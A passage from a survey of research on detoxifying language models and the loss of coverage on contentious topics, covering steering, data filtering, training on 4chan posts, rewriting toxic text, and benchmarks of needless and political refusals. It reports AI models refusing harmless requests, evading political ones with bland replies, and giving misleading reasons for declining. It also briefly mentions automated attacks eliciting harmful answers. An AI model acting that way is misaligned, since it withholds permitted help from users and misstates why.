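| Strong | 14 points | 10% | 8% |

Method B leaves less toxicity at every level of coverage. But a paper that compared a strong setting of A with a weak setting of B would report 10% toxicity for A and 22% for B, making A look more than twice as good. Real curves can also cross, and then the better method depends on how much coverage a user is willing to lose.

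Saglam and Kalogerias plotted toxicity against perplexity and ran two rival steering methods, RAD and SASA, at three strengths each. Perplexity measures the loss of fluency, but a trade-off curve for coverage has to measure what the model loses on the subject itself.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Shao and colleagues describe a tension between aggressive controls, which can damage fluency or meaning, and cautious ones, which can leave subtle toxicity in place. A stronger claim is that no method could escape such a trade-off. The argument for it goes as follows:

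1. Toxic and civil texts about a subject share many of their words.
2. Detoxification methods act on words, or on directions in a model's activations, and not on what a whole text means to a reader.
3. Therefore, a method that makes toxic text about a subject less probable also makes civil text about it less probable.

Toxic and civil texts share some words, but seldom all of them. "Immigrants" occurs both in insults and in writing about housing policy, while "vermin" occurs mostly in insults. The overlap is greatest for polite contempt, where no single word shows that the text is toxic.

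The claim about methods is true of word lists and partly true of steering. A model seems to represent features of a text, such as being toxic or being about immigration, as directions in its activation space. If $v$ is the toxicity direction and $u$ the direction for immigration, both of length 1, then moving the activations a distance $\alpha$ away from toxicity also moves them by $\alpha\,(u\cdot v)$ away from immigration. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* defines a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap, in absolute value, with any other feature. If a model has more features ($N$) than dimensions ($M$), some overlap is inevitable:

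$$\max_{i\neq j}|v_i\cdot v_j|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

This minimum is 0.43 for a toy model with 12 features in 4 dimensions, but only 0.03 for a model with 10,000 features in 1,024 dimensions. Real overlaps may be much larger, because training isn't designed to minimise them. The formula also applies only to the pair of features that overlaps most, so toxicity could in principle overlap with no other feature while the others overlap with each other. Geometry therefore makes side effects of detoxification likely, but it doesn't prove that they must be large.

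The conclusion also fails for a perfect filter, one that rejects every toxic text and nothing else. Suppose 3% of a model's texts are about immigration, and that 10% of those and 2% of all others are toxic. Civil texts about immigration then make up 2.7% of the output before filtering and

$$\frac{0.03\times 0.90}{0.03\times 0.90+0.97\times 0.98}\approx 2.8\%$$

afterwards. Civil coverage rises slightly, because the filter replaces toxic texts with civil ones.

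The opposing view is that the trade-off comes from biased scorers and crude methods. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that Perspective API labels some neutral text as toxic. Its false alarms on texts that mention gay people are an example. A filter with fewer false alarms would remove as much abuse while discarding less harmless text. Newer methods also seem less crude. When Zhang and colleagues detoxified Llama 3.1 8B, its score on school mathematics fell only from 86% to 85%. But ability tests like this one are not evidence about coverage.

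Better scorers would not remove the trade-off entirely, because people disagree about whether some text, such as counterspeech, is toxic. Any setting will delete text that some people consider civil or keep text that others consider toxic. Readers mostly agree about openly abusive text, so there is no similar reason to expect that removing it would greatly reduce coverage. A direct test would run one method with two scorers, Perspective and careful human labels, and compare the curves on civil text about the same subject.

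### Filtering and the ability to recognise toxicity

Longpre and colleagues measured a different drawback of filtering. In 2023 they published results for 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained several of these on versions of the web collection C4 from which they had removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective. To measure how well the models recognised toxicity, they fine-tuned each one on labelled examples from three datasets and tested it on others. The changes in the table are relative to the model trained on unfiltered data.

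| Documents removed | Share kept | Toxic output after non-toxic prompts | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8 | – | – |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic documents only | 92% | 49.6 | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Stricter filtering reduced toxic output, but it also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 cut toxic output by another third but nearly tripled the loss in recognition. The loss was largest on the last round of the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech set, where the score fell from 84.2 without filtering to 75.6.

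Longpre and colleagues also tested the bad-word list from the original version of C4. It reduced recognition by 1.8%, as much as the 0.5 threshold did, so the two filters can be compared on how much they reduce toxic output. Toxic output after toxic prompts fell from 84.6 to 74.7 with the list and to 65.2 with the threshold. Perspective therefore looks like the better filter, although it had an advantage because it was also used to score the output.

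Filtered collections are smaller, and Longpre and colleagues note that this could explain the poorer question answering. Size can't easily explain the poorer recognition of toxicity, because recognition improved when they removed the least toxic documents, which also made the collection smaller. A model apparently needs some abuse in its training data to learn to identify it. Identifying abuse is a separate ability from writing civilly about the groups it targets, so the experiment doesn't directly measure coverage.

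### Adding 4chan posts to the training data

If a model that has seen little abuse represents it poorly, steering that model away from abuse may be harder. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests this by adding toxic text to the training data. The researchers first trained a toy model on artificial sequences instead of language. When one kind of sequence was rare in the training data, its features were more entangled with others, and adding examples of it reduced the entanglement.

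They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a fully open language model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two copies of each version. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so adding posts did not reduce the amount of clean text. General ability barely changed, with MMLU accuracy between 31.2% and 32.8%.

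The researchers tested whether the models represented toxicity more clearly by training a simple classifier on the output of each attention head, using toxic and non-toxic ToxiGen statements. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none. More importantly, more heads had unusually high accuracy, and the steering method, inference-time intervention, uses those heads. It shifts the outputs of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model generates text.

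The table compares the clean model with the 10% version. Perspective measures toxicity from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from each set, and loss is measured on OpenWebText.

| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
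| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model on both prompt sets. With steering, it does better than the clean model on ToxiGen. Weak steering lowers the 4chan model's toxicity to 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model with strong steering has a toxicity of 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. The 4chan model is both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text, so its advantage on these prompts doesn't depend on how one weighs the two.

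On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage nearly vanishes at higher steering strengths when the two models are compared at similar loss. The 4chan model has a toxicity score of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scores 13.33 at 2.88. Comparing the models at the same steering strength would miss this, because the same strength affects the 4chan model much more. With strong steering, the 4chan model appears about half as toxic as the clean one (7.11 against 13.33), but its perplexity is 42% higher.

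To compare the models at equal loss, one can draw a straight line between neighbouring points on the clean model's curve. If these points have losses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and toxicities $T_1$ and $T_2$, the estimated toxicity at loss $c$ is

$$T(c)=T_1+\frac{c-c_1}{c_2-c_1}\,(T_2-T_1)$$

| Loss | Prompts | Clean model (estimated) | 10% 4chan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | ToxiGen | 34.5 | 16.3 |
| 2.65 | RealToxicityPrompts | 23.8 | 20.1 |
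| 2.85 | ToxiGen | 21.4 | 8.2 |
| 2.85 | RealToxicityPrompts | 14.7 | 14.3 |

The last difference, 0.4 points, is too small to mean much, since rounding in the losses could account for most of it. The clean model has no setting with a loss near 3.23, so none of its scores can be fairly compared with the 4chan model's lowest score.

One possible reason for the difference between prompt sets is that the researchers also used ToxiGen to train the classifiers on the attention heads. If they used the same classifiers to choose the heads and directions for steering, as seems likely, the steering was based on data from ToxiGen but not from RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan model's advantage may then come partly from representing the sort of toxicity found in ToxiGen.

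Preference optimisation gives stronger evidence that the benefit extends to RealToxicityPrompts. After it, the clean model scored 29.67 at a loss of 2.71, and the 10% model scored 13.02 at a loss of 2.73. Even the steered clean model would score about 20 at a loss of 2.73. Supervised fine-tuning showed little benefit, with scores of 28.00 for the clean model and 25.78 for the 10% model.

With strong steering, automated attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference is only 15 prompts and could be due to chance, and the comparison is again not adjusted for the 4chan model's higher loss.

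The researchers picked the 10% version because it had the lowest toxicity after steering, so the comparison somewhat favours it. With larger shares of 4chan text, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. The researchers recommend that developers find the best share by experiment.

None of these results measures coverage by topic. Weak steering raised the 4chan model's average loss on OpenWebText by only 0.03. But if that whole increase fell on a topic that makes up 2% of the text, the loss on that topic would have risen by 1.5.

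Adding 4chan text may also fail to separate abuse from the groups it targets. Using a different set of toxic comments, the researchers found the toxicity direction in two of the models and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to it. The clean model's list includes "Gay" and "rapper", and the list for the model trained with 4chan posts includes "Jew" and "Jews". The directions used for steering may differ, but if they are close to similar tokens, steering would make the model less likely to mention these groups. Measuring the loss on civil text about each group, before and after steering, would show whether this happens.

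### Rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

Deleting a toxic document also removes any facts and arguments in it. Rewriting the document could keep them, and several research groups have tried this since 2025.

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) sampled 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board and had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove the toxic content while keeping the rest. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of conversations that Gemini invented from scratch. The rewritten posts were nearly as varied as the originals and more varied than the invented conversations. Average overlap in two-word sequences between texts was 0.0037 for the originals, 0.0038 for the rewrites and 0.012 for the invented conversations.

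The starting score of 0.19 also gives reason to doubt the Olmo experiment's assumption that 4chan text is almost completely toxic. The experiment's posts come from the same collection, and if most of them are as mild as this average suggests, the "10% toxic data" contained a lot of rude but harmless chat and ordinary political argument, which might account for part of the benefit. Adding the same amount of civil forum text to another model's training data would show how much of the benefit comes from such text.

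Jiang and colleagues also tested whether facts survived the rewriting. A smaller Gemini model trained on the rewritten posts answered 92% of 5,000 quiz questions correctly, more than before the training. However, Gemini rewrote the posts and extracted the facts for the quiz under the same instructions, so any facts it overlooked would be missing from both the rewritten posts and the quiz. The quiz also doesn't cover opinions, which are often nearly all a political post contains. It would not detect if the rewriting turned "admit fewer immigrants" into "immigration policy is a complex issue".

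*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared deletion with rewriting by training 1.7-billion-parameter models. It measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, not toxicity. All the models had received safety training and then been fine-tuned on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

| Training data | Compliance with harmful requests |
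|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe documents added | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals added too | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added too | 20.0% |

Deleting unsafe text made the models slightly worse, while adding rewritten versions of it made them better. As in the Olmo experiment, exposure to unsafe text seems to help a model avoid producing it.

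Rewriting training text can keep its subject but change how a model learns to write about it. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, a web page with a factual caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent gently explains racism to a child. A model trained on many such texts might learn to discuss lynching only as a moral lesson. A coverage test should therefore include prompts in the original style, such as captions and news reports.

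A follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied when the rewritten texts and refusals entered the training data. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and the least safe was the one that saw only safe text throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests differed little, from 35.6% to 37.2%. The largest difference was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where accuracy was 12.7% when the added texts were present from the start and 6.0% with safe text only. The added texts may have preserved facts that deletion removed, or their question-and-answer style may have helped with the test.

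Rewriting toxic text does not always work better than deleting it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) studied stereotypes in small models trained on about 100 million words. Deleting toxic sentences reduced stereotyping considerably but slightly harmed the models' language ability. Having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite those sentences instead improved ability slightly but reduced stereotyping only a little, perhaps because the rewrites introduced Llama's own biases. Deleting an equal number of non-toxic sentences from another copy of the data caused the same loss of ability without the same fall in stereotyping, so the models lost ability because they had less text, and stereotyping fell because the toxic text was gone.

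A third option is to keep the toxic text but train the model to associate it with an instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Qwen2 7B on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from Change My View, with a prompt that asked for a mean or harassing answer. The aim was for the model to learn to be abusive only on request. Four of the five prompts tested lowered its harassment score compared with another prompting method. Inoculation prompting could suit political text well, because the model still learns from the original arguments.

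Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a larger model. The results from Sam and colleagues are consistent with its findings, but their models have only 1.7 billion parameters and were tested on harmful requests. The benefit could be smaller at larger scale. A larger model has more dimensions for keeping features apart, and it usually trains on far more text, which may contain enough abuse for the model to represent toxicity clearly without added 4chan posts.

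## Refusing and avoiding contentious topics

A chat model can get a low toxicity score by declining to answer, without becoming any more polite. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" scores near zero, so a model that declined every political request would get a near-perfect result on a toxicity test, even though it no longer covered politics at all. Developers train chat models to refuse, which base models seldom do, so a test of a chat model has to measure how often it answers as well as how toxic its responses are.

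If a model answers a share $a$ of requests and a share $t$ of its answers are toxic, and refusals are never toxic, then

$$\text{toxic share of all replies}=a\times t$$

Refusals also distort toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 replies is toxic. If a model always answers and 2% of its answers are toxic, this chance is about 40%. If the model instead refuses 60% of the time at random, only 0.8% of its replies are toxic, and the chance falls to $1-0.992^{25}\approx 18\%$, even though the answers it does give are as toxic as before.

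### Four ways of not answering

Suppose a user asks for a short speech arguing that the country should admit fewer immigrants. A civil answer might begin, "We are short of homes, and until we have built them we should admit fewer people." The model could also reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Outright refusal | I can't write speeches about immigration policy. |
| Partial answer | You could mention housing and school places, but I'd rather not write the speech itself. |
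| Bland evasion | Immigration is a complex issue, and thoughtful people hold many different views. |
| Change of subject | Good speeches often open with a story. Would you like some tips on public speaking? |

All four would score near zero for toxicity. After an outright refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere, but evasion is harder to notice, especially for someone who doesn't already know the arguments.

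Researchers disagree about how to count such replies. The grader in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) counted a reply as engagement if it declined a harmful request by directing the user to support services. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the labels "direct answer", "direct refusal" and "indirect refusal", and counts both kinds as refusals. Some graders only search for stock phrases, like the one used for a sample of results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*. Such a grader would probably detect the outright refusal in the table but count the evasion and the change of subject as answers.

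### Tests of needless refusal

Two older benchmarks measure how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. One safe prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Llama 2 refused, saying that it couldn't help to harm any living being, "including a Python process". OR-Bench, from 2024, is larger, with about 80,000 prompts. It also includes toxic prompts that a model should refuse, so that a model can't do well just by answering everything.

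Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight chat models on both benchmarks. A judging model labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Toxic prompts answered unsafely, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
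| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29.7% |
| Teuken 7B | 4.6% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |

Models that refused more harmless prompts were not noticeably less likely to give unsafe answers (the correlation was −0.03). On OR-Bench, Airavata did badly on both measures and Qwen 2.5 did well on both, so safety on these prompts does not require needless refusals. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark, since Airavata appears extremely cautious on OR-Bench but hardly cautious at all on XSTest.

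Some needless refusals resemble the false alarms of toxicity scorers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

Al Hasan and Biswas compared two models as judges. The judges' estimates of needless refusal rates were almost the same (a correlation of 0.99), but their estimates of unsafe answer rates differed (0.36). For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, the rate of unsafe answers to toxic prompts was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. How often a model answers requests is therefore easier to measure reliably than how harmful its answers are.

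The older benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found them close to saturated in August 2026 for six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Stanford AIMS Lab's page on *XSTest* also lists XSTest as saturated.

Newer tests use less familiar or more realistic prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, a set of 340 safe prompts of 12 types, and MS-XSB, a set of multi-turn conversations. In one conversation, a model helps a language learner for a while and then refuses a harmless request. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares a fixed set of prompts with newly generated ones. Claude 3.5 came last on both, complying with 67.2% and 67.8% of harmless requests. GPT-4o fell from third place on the fixed prompts to ninth on the new ones, while Grok 4 rose from sixth to third.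 A good rank on familiar prompts may therefore not carry over to others.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests Beam, an open-weight model, on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam answered 94.7% of them, refused 2.3%, pivoted away from 1.1% and asked for clarification on 1.1%. Among other open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3% and Nemotron 3 Ultra refused 2.7%. Some harmful prompts probably remain in the collection, so a model should refuse a few. These low rates are reassuring about everyday use but not about politics. If 2% of the prompts were political, a model could refuse all of them and still have an overall refusal rate as low as Beam's.

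### SpeechMap

SpeechMap, a volunteer project that began in 2025, measures how models respond to requests to write contentious speech, such as criticism of governments or controversial moral arguments. A judging model labels each reply "complete", "evasive" or "denial", and a model's score is its share of complete replies. Of 569,000 replies from 269 models, 63.6% were complete, 28.3% were denials and 7.4% were evasive.

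These averages combine very different scores. Mistral 3 Large scored 98.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 29.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.8%. Settings can matter as much as the model. Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with its reasoning mode on and 62.6% with it off. After SpeechMap reported a score of about 78% for Grok 4 Fast, its developer, xAI, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). The scores rose to 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without. A model's score therefore applies only to the settings and system prompt the tester used.

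The project later replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to save money, and relabelled the old replies. About 5% of the labels changed, and 97% of those changes were into or out of "evasive". The average share of complete replies barely changed, but Phi-3 Mini's share rose by 10.6 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 6.3. Small differences between models may therefore reflect how the judge labels evasion. The new judge comes from xAI, whose models rank near the top. It was among the more accurate candidates on 400 labelled replies, so there is no particular sign of favouritism, but a judge from a company outside the ranking would be more convincing.

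### The laboratories' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five questions range from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a valid reason. OpenAI's rules for its models determine which reasons for refusing are valid.

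Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI calls political refusals rare but gives no percentage. It also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, up to 10% of those could be biased.

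Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covers the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and the tasks include essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped both sides equally well, acknowledged opposing views, and complied with the requests.

Llama 4 Maverick refused most often, at 9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3%, while Grok 4 hardly ever refused. The two Claude models, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% to 97% for even-handedness, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 35% of its responses, a figure that Anthropic corrected from 28% on 24 November 2025.

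Both companies used their own models as graders, but Anthropic also checked its results with GPT-5. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, while people agreed on 85% in a similar evaluation. The two models' refusal scores had a correlation of 0.82. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude's grades seemed to depend more than GPT-5's on whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

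Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, whereas its successor, Sonnet 4.6, completed only 29% of requests on SpeechMap. The models differ, but the difference in prompts probably matters more. Anthropic's paired prompts include many ordinary requests, such as evaluating evidence, while SpeechMap's are designed to find the limits of what models will write. Anthropic also tested Claude with the system prompt from its public chatbot, which includes instructions about political balance. Neither figure shows how often Claude refuses political requests in general.

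### Criticism of governments

The clearest evidence of uneven refusals comes from a comparison of countries. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026. It compared five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five places that have no such laws or seldom enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

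The models received requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in each place. They refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Evasive responses, such as a "satirical" poem containing no criticism, counted as refusals. The automatic labels matched human judgments 97% of the time.

All the requests were in English and came from Australia, so the models were not adapting to a local user. It is still unclear whether the models learned caution from their training data or developers restricted them deliberately. A simple explanation based on local law doesn't fit Taiwan either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places.

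### When declining is justified

There are good reasons to decline some political requests. The Oversight Board also asked for arguments and limericks in favour of violence against leaders, and the models refused more than 90% of these requests for both groups of countries. Few people would count that as a loss of legitimate speech. Large-scale propaganda is another worry, since one person could use a chat model to write thousands of versions of a misleading advertisement. Anthropic says it has trained Claude not to produce rhetoric for political advertising or propaganda. But it also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and a persuasive speech could fall under either rule.

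A chatbot that told millions of people which party to support could have a lot of influence, so its developer may reasonably want it to stay neutral. OpenAI therefore counts it as bias when a model gives its own political opinions. The Oversight Board, however, asked models for yes-or-no opinions about governments and counted balanced replies without a verdict as refusals, so it found that the models refused 41% of the opinion requests. The same balanced reply could pass one test and fail the other, so it is best to report requests for opinions separately from requests for help with writing.

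One argument against declining to write criticism of governments is that such criticism is a normal part of politics. Because developers build many products on the same model, one model's refusals can limit what people write in all of them. The Oversight Board also found that models give misleading reasons for declining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, with the explanation that its rule applied to politicians of every country, but it wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that studies and defends free expression, warns that the threat of penalties under European law could lead companies to restrict lawful political content.

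A user who is refused an answer can try another model, and SpeechMap's results show that some are permissive. Trying another helps less when a model evades the question, because the user may not realise that anything is missing.

Whether a refusal is fair depends partly on whether the rule behind it concerns the task or the viewpoint. A model that refuses to write attack advertisements treats the parties alike only if it refuses supporters of every party. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports refusal rates separately for left- and right-leaning requests, so their tests don't show whether models refuse one side more often, although Anthropic's paired requests are well suited to measuring this. OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts affected its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones, but that finding concerns the slant of the answers, not how often the models refused.

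### Reporting toxicity and answers together

A toxicity test of chat models should report what share of requests each model answers and how toxic those answers are, broken down by topic and by side of the debate. In this invented example, two models each receive 1,000 civil requests for arguments about immigration, half for admitting more immigrants and half for admitting fewer.

| | Model A, admit more | Model A, admit fewer | Model B, admit more | Model B, admit fewer |
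|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Answered | 480 (96%) | 470 (94%) | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) |
| Toxic answers | 19 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Toxic share of all replies | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Toxic share of answers | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |

Model B's answers are toxic more often than model A's (6% compared with 4%), but model B scores better on the usual measure, the toxic share of all replies, because it answers only 40% of requests, compared with 95% for model A. It also appears perfectly even-handed on this measure, because it refuses four-fifths of the requests from the side for which its answers are toxic three times as often. If model B answered as often as model A, with its toxicity rate for each side unchanged, about 7.6% of its replies would be toxic.

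Al Hasan and Biswas also argue for measuring refusals and harmful answers together. However, they measure refusals on harmless prompts and unsafe answers on toxic ones, so their two rates can't be combined to give the toxicity of the answers. A joint report needs both rates from the same prompts. Partial and evasive replies should have their own columns, since judges disagree about them most.

The toxicity of answers can mislead too, because models can refuse some requests. Suppose one request in ten is provocative and leads to a toxic answer 30% of the time, while the others do so 1% of the time. If a model answers everything, 3.9% of its answers are toxic. If another model writes in the same way but refuses the provocative requests, only 1% of its answers are toxic. Researchers can remove the effect of refusals by comparing the two models only on requests that both answered, where each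 would have a toxicity of 1%. People should also read the refused requests, because refusing a demand for insults is very different from refusing a civil question on a heated subject.

Refusals also leave fewer answers to score, so a model that often refuses needs more test requests. Model B's 12%, for example, comes from only 100 answers and has a margin of error of about six percentage points. To test detoxification itself, the researcher would compare the share of requests the model answers before and after treatment, both on contentious topics and on an uncontroversial one such as football.
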